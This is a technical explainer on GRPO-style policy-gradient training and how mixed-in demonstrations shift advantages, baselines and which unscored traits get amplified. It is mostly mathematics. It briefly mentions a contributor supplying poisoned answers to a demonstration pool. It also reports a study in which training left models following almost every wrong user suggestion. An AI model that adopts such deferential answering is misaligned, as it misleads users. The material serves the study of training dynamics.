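# How Mixing Demonstrations into Policy-Gradient Training Changes Which Behaviors Are Amplified

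## Policy gradients, demonstrations and the terms needed

Policy-gradient training is a family of reinforcement-learning methods. In each round of training, a language model generates several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human preferences, or from a mechanical check, such as comparing the final line of a calculation with the known result. Wolfe's *GRPO++* describes mechanical checks as the usual choice for reasoning models.

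Plain policy-gradient training uses only answers that the model generated. Developers increasingly add demonstrations, which are answers from a stronger model, a person or another machine. The policy-gradient update was designed for the model's own answers and treats demonstrations differently. A behavior in a demonstration can therefore grow much faster or more slowly than its reward alone would justify.

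### The basic update

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in $y$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. This distribution over answers is called the policy. An own sample is an answer drawn from the policy, or from its version just before the update. Training on own samples is called on-policy, and training on answers from another distribution is called off-policy.

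The aim is to maximize the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. A checker that returns 0 or 1 has no slope to follow, so the derivation takes a detour through the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient into an average over sampled answers:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

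REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, estimates this average from samples and takes a step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more probable. The difference $r-b$ is the advantage. The update raises the answer's log-probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change.

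The baseline $b$ is there to reduce noise. Without it, a correct answer to an easy question gets the same weight as a correct answer to a question the model almost never solves. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that subtracting a baseline does not bias the result, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own answers is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. The average over demonstrations is generally not zero, so the choice of baseline changes the direction of training as well as its noise.

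The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the same advantage multiplies all of them. If a correct proof opens with a stock phrase, the update raises the probability of the phrase along with that of the proof. An unscored trait is a feature like this phrase that the reward does not measure. In the model's own samples, a trait unrelated to correctness appears in both good and bad answers, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel.

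### From PPO to GRPO

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers want to take several gradient steps on each batch of answers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reported that taking several steps with the plain update often led to destructively large changes in the policy. The paper's method, PPO, limits how far each batch can move the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, the version that limits changes by clipping averaged 0.82, while the version with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39.

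PPO takes its baseline from a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The full objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

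with

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | the prompt |
| $G$ | the number of answers in the group |
| $y_{i,t}$, $y_{i,<t}$ | token $t$ of answer $i$, and the tokens before it |
| $L_i$ | the length of answer $i$ in tokens |
| $r_i$, $\bar r$, $\sigma_r$ | the reward of answer $i$; the group's mean reward and standard deviation |
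| $A_i$ | the group-relative advantage, the same for every token of answer $i$ |
| $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | the current policy, and the version that generated the group |
| $p_{i,t}$, $p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ | the probabilities that $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ give to token $t$ of answer $i$, after the prompt and the earlier tokens |
| $\rho_{i,t}$ | the importance ratio of the token |
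| $\varepsilon$ | the clipping limit, 0.2 in the original PPO work |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, $\beta$ | a frozen reference model, a measure of distance from it, and the weight of that penalty |

Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation (0.433) changes these to about 1.73 and −0.58. The division inflates the advantages in groups that are nearly unanimous, and Hotaj (2026), in *grpo loss*, notes that most later implementations leave it out. Many also drop the distance penalty. The group mean includes the answer's own reward, but Lambert shows that this only rescales the advantage by a constant, $(G-1)/G$, which is seven eighths in a group of eight.

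The importance ratio corrects for the difference between the policy that generated an answer and the policy now in training. If the current policy is twice as likely to produce an answer as the policy that generated it, that answer should count double. The exact correction uses the ratio for the whole answer, which is the product of its token ratios. This product becomes unmanageable over a long answer. For example, a thousand token ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000. GRPO therefore weights each token by its own ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a biased approximation, and that the theory behind it guarantees improvement only while the two policies stay close.

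Clipping is the brake. Once a token with a positive advantage has a ratio above $1+\varepsilon$, its gradient drops to zero, and the same happens to a token with a negative advantage and a ratio below $1-\varepsilon$. In all other cases the gradient passes through, including when the policy has moved the wrong way and needs to come back. Without the length and distance terms, the update that results is

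$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i}\sum_{t}A_i\;\rho_{i,t}\;M_{i,t}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

where $M_{i,t}$ is 0 for a clipped token and 1 for any other. In the original GRPO runs the last two factors had almost nothing to do. *DeepSeekMath* describes 64 answers per question and a single update after each round of sampling, so the current and old policies were still identical and the ratios stood at 1.

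### Why own samples can run out

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes one such group. Of eight attempts at a problem, four hit the 8,192-token limit without ever calling the code interpreter, a fifth was cut off after one failed call, and three used up their eight turns and ended with a wrong program. A developer could learn something from each of these different failures, but GRPO's gradient on the group was exactly zero and would remain zero under any rescaling.

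If a single sample succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ samples fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with 16 samples, about 18.5% of groups contain no success at $p=0.1$, but only 0.33% at $p=0.3$. A group is informative only if it mixes successes and failures, which has probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. On hard problems, where $p$ is small, this is roughly $Gp$, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*. At one success in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are informative.

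Such problems are common. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems in a hard mathematics set, even with 16 tries at each. Developers can save computation by discarding the dead groups and sampling more prompts, but this does not produce a correct answer where the model has none, whereas a demonstration does.

### How demonstrations enter training

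The most direct way to mix in a demonstration is to put it into the group. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) combined one answer from a stronger model with seven from the model being trained and computed advantages over all eight, a method they called Mixed-Policy GRPO. Like the other samples, the demonstration then has a reward, an advantage and, in principle, an importance ratio. Its reward also changes the other samples' advantages because it enters the group mean.

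A developer can instead keep the demonstration out of the group and add a separate imitation loss, which raises the log-probability of every demonstrated token. In the general form that *DeepSeekMath* uses to compare training methods, imitation has a coefficient of 1 where GRPO has the advantage, so the reward affects training only through any filtering of the data. Imitation can come before reinforcement learning or run alongside it, as in CHORD, which *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as adjusting the weight of the imitation term during training. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found that imitation before reinforcement learning raised first-try accuracy but quickly narrowed the range of answers, and that after about 100 rounds of reinforcement learning the model solved fewer problems within 64 tries.

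Some methods place the opening of a correct solution after the prompt and let the policy finish it. Setlur and colleagues block the gradient on the borrowed tokens, so the update reinforces only what the policy generated. In their experiments, this reached the same training reward twice as fast as imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and the trained model often used strategies other than the one in the borrowed opening. Beliaev adjusts the length of the opening during training to keep the success rate near 50%, then removes it. With equal training computation, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy on held-out problems.

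Hints stay closer to on-policy training than the other routes because the policy samples its answers given the hint. It is uncertain whether the gain lasts once the hint is removed. Xia and colleagues contrast a hint to try factoring an expression, which the model might have thought of unaided, with a hint that supplies the factors. Success with the second hint depends heavily on having it, and they show that the more success depends on a hint, the weaker the guarantee of success without it.

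Answers can also come from other models in training. *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026) trains a large model on answers generated by a small model and computes importance ratios against the small model's token probabilities. Several participants could pool answers in the same way, and one of them might contribute poisoned answers. The demonstration pool is the collection from which training draws its demonstrations, whatever their origin.

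Training on demonstrations differs from the mild off-policyness of ordinary training runs, for which Hotaj gives two causes. The first is that developers take several gradient steps on one batch, or let generation run ahead of training, so the samples are slightly stale. The second is that the software that generates answers usually computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the model, even when both use the same parameters. In both cases, the samples come from a near copy of the current policy, their token probabilities are recorded, and most ratios are close to 1. PPO and GRPO were designed for this situation, and *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) describes GRPO's objective as effective while the data are fresh. A demonstration, however, may contain tokens to which the policy gives a probability of one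 in ten thousand, and one written by a human comes with no token probabilities.

### A yardstick for reinforcement

To call a behavior over-reinforced one needs a standard, and the natural one is the on-policy gradient of expected reward. With the policy's average reward on the prompt, $J(x)$, as the baseline, that gradient gives each answer the coefficient

$$c^*(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-J(x)\big)$$

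How strongly a policy gradient reinforces an answer depends on how often the policy produces it and how much better than average it scores. A demonstration is over-reinforced if training raises its probability more than it would for one of the policy's own samples with the same reward, and under-reinforced if training raises it less.

Suppose a policy uses a solution method in one of every thousand answers, and the method earns a reward of 1 when the average reward is 0.2. Its advantage is 0.8, so its on-policy coefficient is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. If a demonstration of the method fills one place in every group of eight, with the same advantage and no correction for its off-policy origin, the coefficient becomes 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1, which is 125 times as large.

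Over-reinforcement in this sense can be intentional. A developer who adds a correct solution to a problem the model never solves wants that solution's probability to grow faster than the on-policy gradient would allow, because the gradient is near zero when the probability is near zero. Other standards besides the on-policy gradient are also defensible. Yao and colleagues derive the group-relative update without assuming that the answers come from the policy, though they add that their derivation does not guarantee convergence to the best policy on arbitrary data. The on-policy gradient is useful as a standard because it is tied to the quantity that training is supposed to maximize and stays fixed while the training recipe varies.

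How far a demonstration inside a group departs from that yardstick, given how often it appears, depends on the three factors in GRPO's update. The first is the demonstration's advantage, which is calculated from a group mean that includes its own reward. The second is the weight given to its tokens, when the probabilities its source assigned to them may be unknown or ignored. The third is which of its tokens are clipped.

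## How a demonstration changes the advantages in its group

When the reward is pass or fail, a demonstration's own advantage and its effect on the other advantages in the group depend only on how many answers in the group succeed.

### Advantages under pass/fail reward

Let a group of $G$ answers contain $s$ successes with reward 1 and $f=G-s$ failures with reward 0. The mean reward is $s/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{sf}/G$, so

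$$A_{\text{success}}=\frac{f/G}{\sqrt{sf}/G}=\sqrt{\frac fs},\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=\frac{-s/G}{\sqrt{sf}/G}=-\sqrt{\frac sf}$$

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu et al., 2026) derives the same pair of formulas with failures scored −1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. The formulas depend only on the number of successes and failures in the group, so they treat an answer the policy wrote the same as one it would almost never write.

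If a group of eight contains one successful demonstration and $k$ of the policy's own seven samples succeed, the group has $s=k+1$ successes and $f=7-k$ failures. The demonstration and the successful samples get the same advantage, so the table lists them together as successes. The total push is the sum of the positive advantages in the group.

| $k$ | Each success | Each failure | Total push | Each success, undivided | Each failure, undivided | Total push, undivided |
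|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 3.87 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 3.87 | 0.375 | −0.625 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 |
| 7 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

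The demonstration's advantage shrinks as the policy learns to solve the problem. Yan and colleagues count this as a strength of Mixed-Policy GRPO, because the model imitates the demonstration while it fails, and its own successes take precedence once it has some. A demonstration and one of the model's successes in the same group always have equal advantages, so "precedence" is a little strong. At $k=6$, the model's successes outweigh the demonstration only because there are six of them. *MOER* (2026), a more recent method, still computes advantages over the joint group.

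If all eight samples in a group come from the policy and all fail, every advantage is zero. Replacing one with a successful demonstration gives the demonstration an advantage of 2.65 and lowers the advantage of each of the seven remaining failures from 0 to −0.38. If exactly one of the policy's eight samples succeeds, its advantage is 2.65. Replacing a failure with a successful demonstration lowers that advantage to 1.73 and lowers the advantage of each remaining failure from −0.38 to −0.58. The policy's first success of its own on a hard problem therefore gets an advantage about a third smaller than it would have without the demonstration.

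If the policy solves the prompt with probability $p$, the undivided advantage of a successful demonstration averages $\tfrac78(1-p)$, the same as for a successful sample in a group of eight drawn from the policy. Any over-reinforcement therefore comes from the demonstration's guaranteed place in every group. A successful demonstration also lowers the average undivided advantage of the policy's own successes in its group to $\tfrac68(1-p)$.

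### The effect of dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards triples the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight, from 0.875 to 2.65, but only doubles the advantage of each success in an evenly split group. Yan and colleagues left this division out, so no demonstration in their runs had an advantage above 0.875.

Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, also left out division by the standard deviation when they trained models on new facts by adding a reference answer to each group. Their reason was that division shrinks advantages when a group has one correct answer and the other samples fail. But with rewards of 0 and 1, division increases advantages. The standard deviation never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage, and more than doubles them in groups with a single success.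 Leaving it out may still be a good choice, but doing so weakens the demonstration's effect on unsolved prompts unless the developer raises the step size.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is riskier with graded rewards. Suppose seven of the model's own samples all score the same and a demonstration scores slightly higher. The demonstration's advantage is $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ whether the gap is 1 or 0.01, because the gap cancels. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, which produce the same advantages after division as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In that work, training improved faster and peaked higher when the developers subtracted the mean and multiplied by a fixed factor of 6 instead. The paper describes division as often reasonable for pass/fail rewards.

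With graded rewards, a demonstration can also reverse the sign of the advantage of one of the policy's own samples. If six of the policy's samples score 0.30 and a seventh scores 0.36, the average is 0.31, so the update makes the seventh more likely. Adding a demonstration with reward 1 lifts the average to about 0.40, and the update now makes the seventh less likely, even though it is the best answer the policy found. *MC-GRPO* (2026) documents such sign flips in small groups of the policy's own samples and replaces the mean with the median, which a single high score barely moves. In this example, the median with the demonstration included is 0.30, so the seventh sample keeps its positive advantage. Under pass/fail reward, a successful sample's advantage can never turn negative, because the mean of a group with both passes and failures lies between 0 and 1.

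### How hard each prompt pushes

The total upward push of a group is the number of successes times the advantage of each:

$$s\sqrt{\frac fs}=\sqrt{sf}$$

The failures' advantages sum to the negative of that total. Because $s+f$ is fixed, the product $sf$ is largest when half the group succeeds. Without division by the standard deviation, the total is $sf/G$, which also peaks there but falls off faster on either side.

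Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, use the same quantity to compare more than twenty ways of weighting policy gradients. They find that GRPO gives a prompt with solve rate $p$ a weight of $\sqrt{pq}$, where $q=1-p$, and that the version without division gives it $pq$. They trained models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming and software-engineering tasks. Solve rates rose fastest on prompts near the peak of the weight. Most prompts were harder than that, so the version without division improved solve rates on fairly easy prompts while hard prompts lagged.

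This showed up when the models had many attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the share of unsolved problems falls roughly as $k^{-b}$ with the number of attempts $k$. The exponent $b$ was 0.39 before training and 0.34 after training with the undivided weight, so extra attempts had become less useful. With a weight of $pq^2$, which peaks at a solve rate of one third, $b$ stayed at 0.39. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, weights that peaked at solve rates between 0.25 and 0.4 gave the best chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts.

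A successful demonstration also shifts training effort toward hard prompts, because it raises the group's success rate above the policy's own. A prompt's weight now peaks when the policy solves three of its seven attempts (43%). The change is larger for prompts the policy never solves, which have no weight in ordinary GRPO. With one demonstration per group, they get 66% of the maximum weight (2.65 out of 4), or 44% if advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. When many prompts in the training set are unsolved, much of the update therefore comes from groups whose only success is a demonstration.

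Adding more demonstrations to the group lowers the advantage of each one but raises their total. With four successful demonstrations and four of the policy's own failures, each demonstration has an advantage of 1, compared with 2.65 for a single demonstration among seven failures, and the total rises to 4. The $pq^2$ weight used by Decugis and colleagues helped on hard prompts, but they trained without demonstrations, so their results don't show whether this shift would help too. Reweighting the policy's own successes reinforces behavior it can already produce, while a demonstration may push it toward very different behavior.

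### Why unscored traits grow

The advantages also determine what happens to unscored traits. Let $z_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ has a given trait and 0 if it does not. The net push on the trait is the average of $A_iz_i$. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so subtracting the trait's mean $\bar z$ changes nothing:

$$\frac1G\sum_iA_iz_i=\frac1G\sum_i\frac{(r_i-\bar r)(z_i-\bar z)}{\sigma_r}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,z)}{\sigma_r}$$

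Training amplifies a trait if the answers that have it score higher than the rest of the group, whether or not the trait affected their scores.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the matching rule for the policy itself. Let $\omega(y)$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of answer $y$. For any trait that is a fixed property of the text, the change in its frequency $T$ is exactly

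$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}(\omega(y),z(y))$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait's average in a population. If a step multiplies each probability by about $1+\eta A(y)$ for some small $\eta$, the right-hand side becomes $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(A,z)$, which the group formula estimates. The approximation is only first-order, since answers share parameters and a real step also changes the probabilities of answers outside the group.

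Soubki and colleagues tested the exact rule on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. They varied how often the suggestion was right. When it was right in 10% or 25% of training questions, the model ended up ignoring wrong suggestions. When it was right in 75% or 90%, two of three training runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion, and one of three did so at 50%. The summed covariances matched the measured change to within 0.016 on average. The rule accounts for a change step by step but does not forecast it, as the differences between runs illustrate.

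In a simpler simulation with a finite list of answers, a trait that no answer displays cannot rise or fall, however useful it might be. When a policy trains only on its own samples, a trait grows only if the policy already shows it and it happens to correlate with success. A demonstration removes both limits, because if seven of the policy's own samples lack the trait and a successful demonstration has it, that one answer makes the covariance positive.

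The effect over many groups has a simple form. Suppose successful demonstrations show a trait with frequency $z_D$ and own samples show it with frequency $z_\pi$, regardless of whether they succeed. The own samples' advantages sum to $-A_D$, where $A_D$ is the demonstration's advantage, so the expected push on the trait is

$$\frac{A_D\,(z_D-z_\pi)}{G}$$

Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of demonstrations and 10% of the model's own samples. In a group of one demonstration and seven of the model's own samples, the average push toward the phrase is 0.26 when none of the seven succeeds, 0.10 when three do, and zero when all do. If the phrase were equally common in both sources, the push would average zero. The phrase is amplified because it is more common in the demonstrations, which come from a different source and score higher, even though it doesn't make answers more likely to be correct.

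The same mechanism can also make a trait less common. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes a case where developers add constructed answers to the original group and compute advantages jointly. The model's own failures then get larger negative advantages. Because failures tend to be longer than successes, the update penalizes length even though the reward does not. Answers became shorter, the policy's entropy (the spread of its token probabilities) collapsed, and performance fell.

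### Lucky guesses

An answer that is correct by luck gets the same advantage as it would with sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the advantage that comes from guessing. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include four correct answers on average. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$.

A policy can get some open-ended mathematics problems right by guessing common answers. Wang and colleagues found that 56% of the problems in a training set of about 7,500 had answers from a small set, mostly integers between −100 and 100. A policy that always answers "2" would solve 2.69% of the problems, and the ten most common answers cover 20.6%.

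The covariance rule casts doubt on the conclusion that GRPO teaches models to guess, at least in the simplest case. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are guesses and only one is correct. The 15 wrong answers have advantages of about −0.26 each, which exactly cancel the correct answer's 3.87, so guessing gets no net push. Training instead reinforces whatever distinguishes the lucky answer, such as the option it chose. If other answers in the group succeeded by reasoning, guessing covaries with failure and declines. Lucky guesses do add noise, but a steady push toward guessing needs another cause.

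The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every success the same advantage $c$ and every failure $-c\,s/f$, so the advantages still sum to zero. When used to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model with 16 answers per problem, SignBalance reached an average accuracy of 36.61% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.24% for GRPO and 36.27% for DAPO, another GRPO variant. The largest gain over GRPO was on SAT-Math, from 65.62% to 71.88%, but the percentages are consistent with a 64-question test, where that gain would be four questions. On MATH-500, which has open-ended answers, SignBalance scored 53.6%, below GRPO's 56.6%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain over GRPO shrank to about one percentage point.

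Under SignBalance, a successful demonstration would keep the advantage $c$, without fading, until all of the model's own samples succeeded. The total push would be $c\,s$, which grows with the number of successes, so training effort would shift toward easy prompts. Decugis and colleagues found that shifting effort toward hard prompts improved results over many attempts. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than success over many attempts, so both findings could hold.

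A demonstration can also reach the right final answer by luck, through a broken derivation. A checker that looks only at the final answer will pass it, and on an unsolved prompt it gets the full advantage of 2.65. The group has no samples with the same derivation and a wrong answer, whose negative advantages would offset it. A flawed demonstration is therefore more of a problem than a flawed sample from the model itself with the same reward.

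### Bias in small groups

With so few answers, the group mean is a rough estimate of the policy's true success rate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, show that this estimate is biased in groups that mix successes and failures, the only groups that produce an update. On hard prompts, it is too high on average because groups with no success are left out. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, the mean reward in mixed groups of eight averages 17.6%. Correct answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit, and by the same logic, wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty.

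Yang and colleagues prove that, for groups of $G$ answers with $G$ between 2 and 8 and evenly distributed success rates, a mixed group underestimates the advantage more than 78% of the time on prompts with a success rate below 25%. When the success rate is below $1/G$, a mixed group always underestimates the advantage, because its mean is at least $1/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

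A successful demonstration raises the baseline. On the prompt the model solves 10% of the time, the mean reward of one demonstration and seven of the model's own samples averages 21%. Groups in which all seven of the model's samples fail still contribute to the gradient, whereas ordinary GRPO would ignore them.

Whether the bias needs correcting is less clear. Yang and colleagues state that the group mean is unbiased over all groups, including those that produce no update. Their fix tracks the model's success rate across batches and gives more weight to prompts that are hard by that measure. They report that adding it to GRPO and its variants improves results on five mathematics benchmarks. Decugis and colleagues classify the fix as a way to reweight prompts by difficulty. This seems the better description, since giving hard prompts more weight may help whether or not GRPO's estimates for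 them were biased.

### Computing the mean from own samples only

The side effects on the model's own samples come from including the demonstration's reward in their baseline. A developer can avoid them by averaging over only the seven own samples. The demonstration's undivided advantage is then $1-k/7$, compared with $\tfrac78(1-k/7)$ in the joint group. The joint value is smaller because including an answer's reward in its own baseline shrinks its advantage. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) removes this shrinkage for own samples by averaging over only the other answers. Leaving the demonstration out of the mean therefore changes the demonstration's advantage little and mainly affects the model's samples.

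Another option is to treat the demonstrations as a separate group. A lone demonstration has no others in its group to be compared with, so *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* uses the demonstration's reward as its advantage, which amounts to ordinary imitation of correct answers. The table shows the undivided values for one successful demonstration and seven of the model's own samples.

| Baseline | Demonstration at $k=0$ | Demonstration at $k=6$ | Own failure at $k=0$ | Own failure at $k=6$ |
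|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint mean | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.875 |
| Own-sample mean | 1 | 0.143 | 0 | −0.857 |
| Separate groups | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.857 |

The own-sample mean keeps the useful fading and does not affect the failures on unsolved prompts. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it. The policy generates most of each guided answer, and a stronger model guides it at uncertain tokens. Each guided answer's advantage is its excess over the own-sample mean, or zero if that excess is negative, so a failing answer does no harm. A multiplier reduces the positive values as training goes on.

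*One Offset, Two Directions* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2026) studies a more general rule on groups with four subgroups, each following a different solution strategy. It moves each subgroup's baseline partway from the joint mean toward the subgroup's own mean, or in the opposite direction, which favors the more successful strategies. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the share an 8-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts rose from 65.6% to 66.4% when baselines moved toward the subgroup means, and to 69.1% when they moved away. Ordinary GRPO without strategies reached 66.8%. If the subgroups were demonstrations and the model's own samples, moving baselines away from the subgroup means would favor the demonstrations even more than the joint mean does. Moving them all the way to the subgroup means would leave a lone demonstration with no advantage.

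*RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of joint and separate baselines. It mixed fresh samples with answers generated by earlier versions of the same model, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 mathematics problems. With eight answers of each kind, average accuracy was 43.6% with separate baselines and 27.2% with a joint one. With four of each, it was 25.9% and 18.2%. Ordinary GRPO, which uses no old answers, scored 39.5% and 21.1% in the corresponding settings, so adding old answers with a joint baseline was worse than leaving them out.

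Part of the gap may come from choosing the old answers with the highest rewards. Where all of these were correct, separate baselines gave them an advantage of zero, but in a joint group they would still have raised the baseline for the fresh samples. The old answers were also much closer to the policy than a stronger model's answers would be, and the comparison covers only one model.

Separate baselines also have a drawback. In a joint group the advantages sum to zero, while the other two rules leave a positive total whenever a demonstration succeeds on a prompt the policy has not mastered. Decugis and colleagues found that a positive total makes entropy collapse and a negative one makes it grow, and they recommend starting with balanced advantages. However, *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* reports entropy collapse with the joint computation, even though its advantages are balanced. Only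 one of the two results comes from a setting with demonstrations, and no experiment described here varies the balance while holding the demonstrations fixed.

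## What happens when samples are not the model's own and nothing corrects for it

The choice between joint and separate baselines matters because demonstrations come from outside the policy. Without a correction for where samples come from, a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged only if the policy generated those samples itself. When uncorrected demonstrations are mixed in, the baseline also affects which behaviors training amplifies.

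### Why the baseline is neutral only on-policy

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero. Leaving the prompt out of the notation,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

A baseline $b$ adds $-b$ times this average to the update, and because the average is zero, so is the added term. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) proves the same for each token given the tokens before it.

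Suppose the answers come from some other distribution $\mu$. The simplest model of a policy has a finite list of answers, each with an adjustable score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ raises the logit of $y$ by 1 and lowers every logit, including that of $y$, by the current probability of the corresponding answer. Averaged over the data, the change to the logit of $y$ is $\mu(y)-\pi(y)$, which is zero for every answer only if the data and the policy have the same distribution.

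Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ therefore adds $\delta(\mu(y)-\pi(y))$ to the push on each answer. If an answer makes up 30% of the data and 5% of the policy's output, lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.025 to its push, even if its reward is 0. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that lowering the baseline pulls the policy toward the data distribution, raising it pushes the policy away, and neither has any effect when the two distributions are identical.

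Weighting each answer by its whole-answer importance ratio makes the baseline neutral again, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains. This works only if the data distribution gives some probability to every answer the policy might produce. A pool with two written solutions per problem covers only those two answers, so the baseline would still matter even with exact weights.

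### How training settles on the second-best action

Yao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three actions. The baseline is the mean reward of the data, 0.58, and the push on each action's logit is the action's share of the data times its reward minus this baseline.

| Action | Reward | Share of the data | Reward minus mean | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.174 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.132 |
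| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.042 |

The table does not include the policy's own probabilities, which drop out because the pushes sum to zero. As long as the data stay fixed, each logit moves at a constant speed, and the probability of the action with the largest push approaches 1. Here that is action 2, which has about half the advantage of action 3 but appears six times as often.

This happens from any starting point. For example, suppose a policy starts out choosing action 3 90% of the time and each of the other two actions 5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.94. With a step size of 1, action 2 becomes more likely than action 3 after 33 updates, and the average reward ends up at 0.8, even though every reward was accurate.

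On-policy training also favors frequent actions at first. If the policy chose the three actions with frequencies 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, its first update would match the one in the table. But its later samples would include action 1 less and less often, which would raise the mean reward. Once the mean passed 0.8, action 2 would score below average and start to decline. With fixed data the mean stays at 0.58, so action 2 always scores above average.

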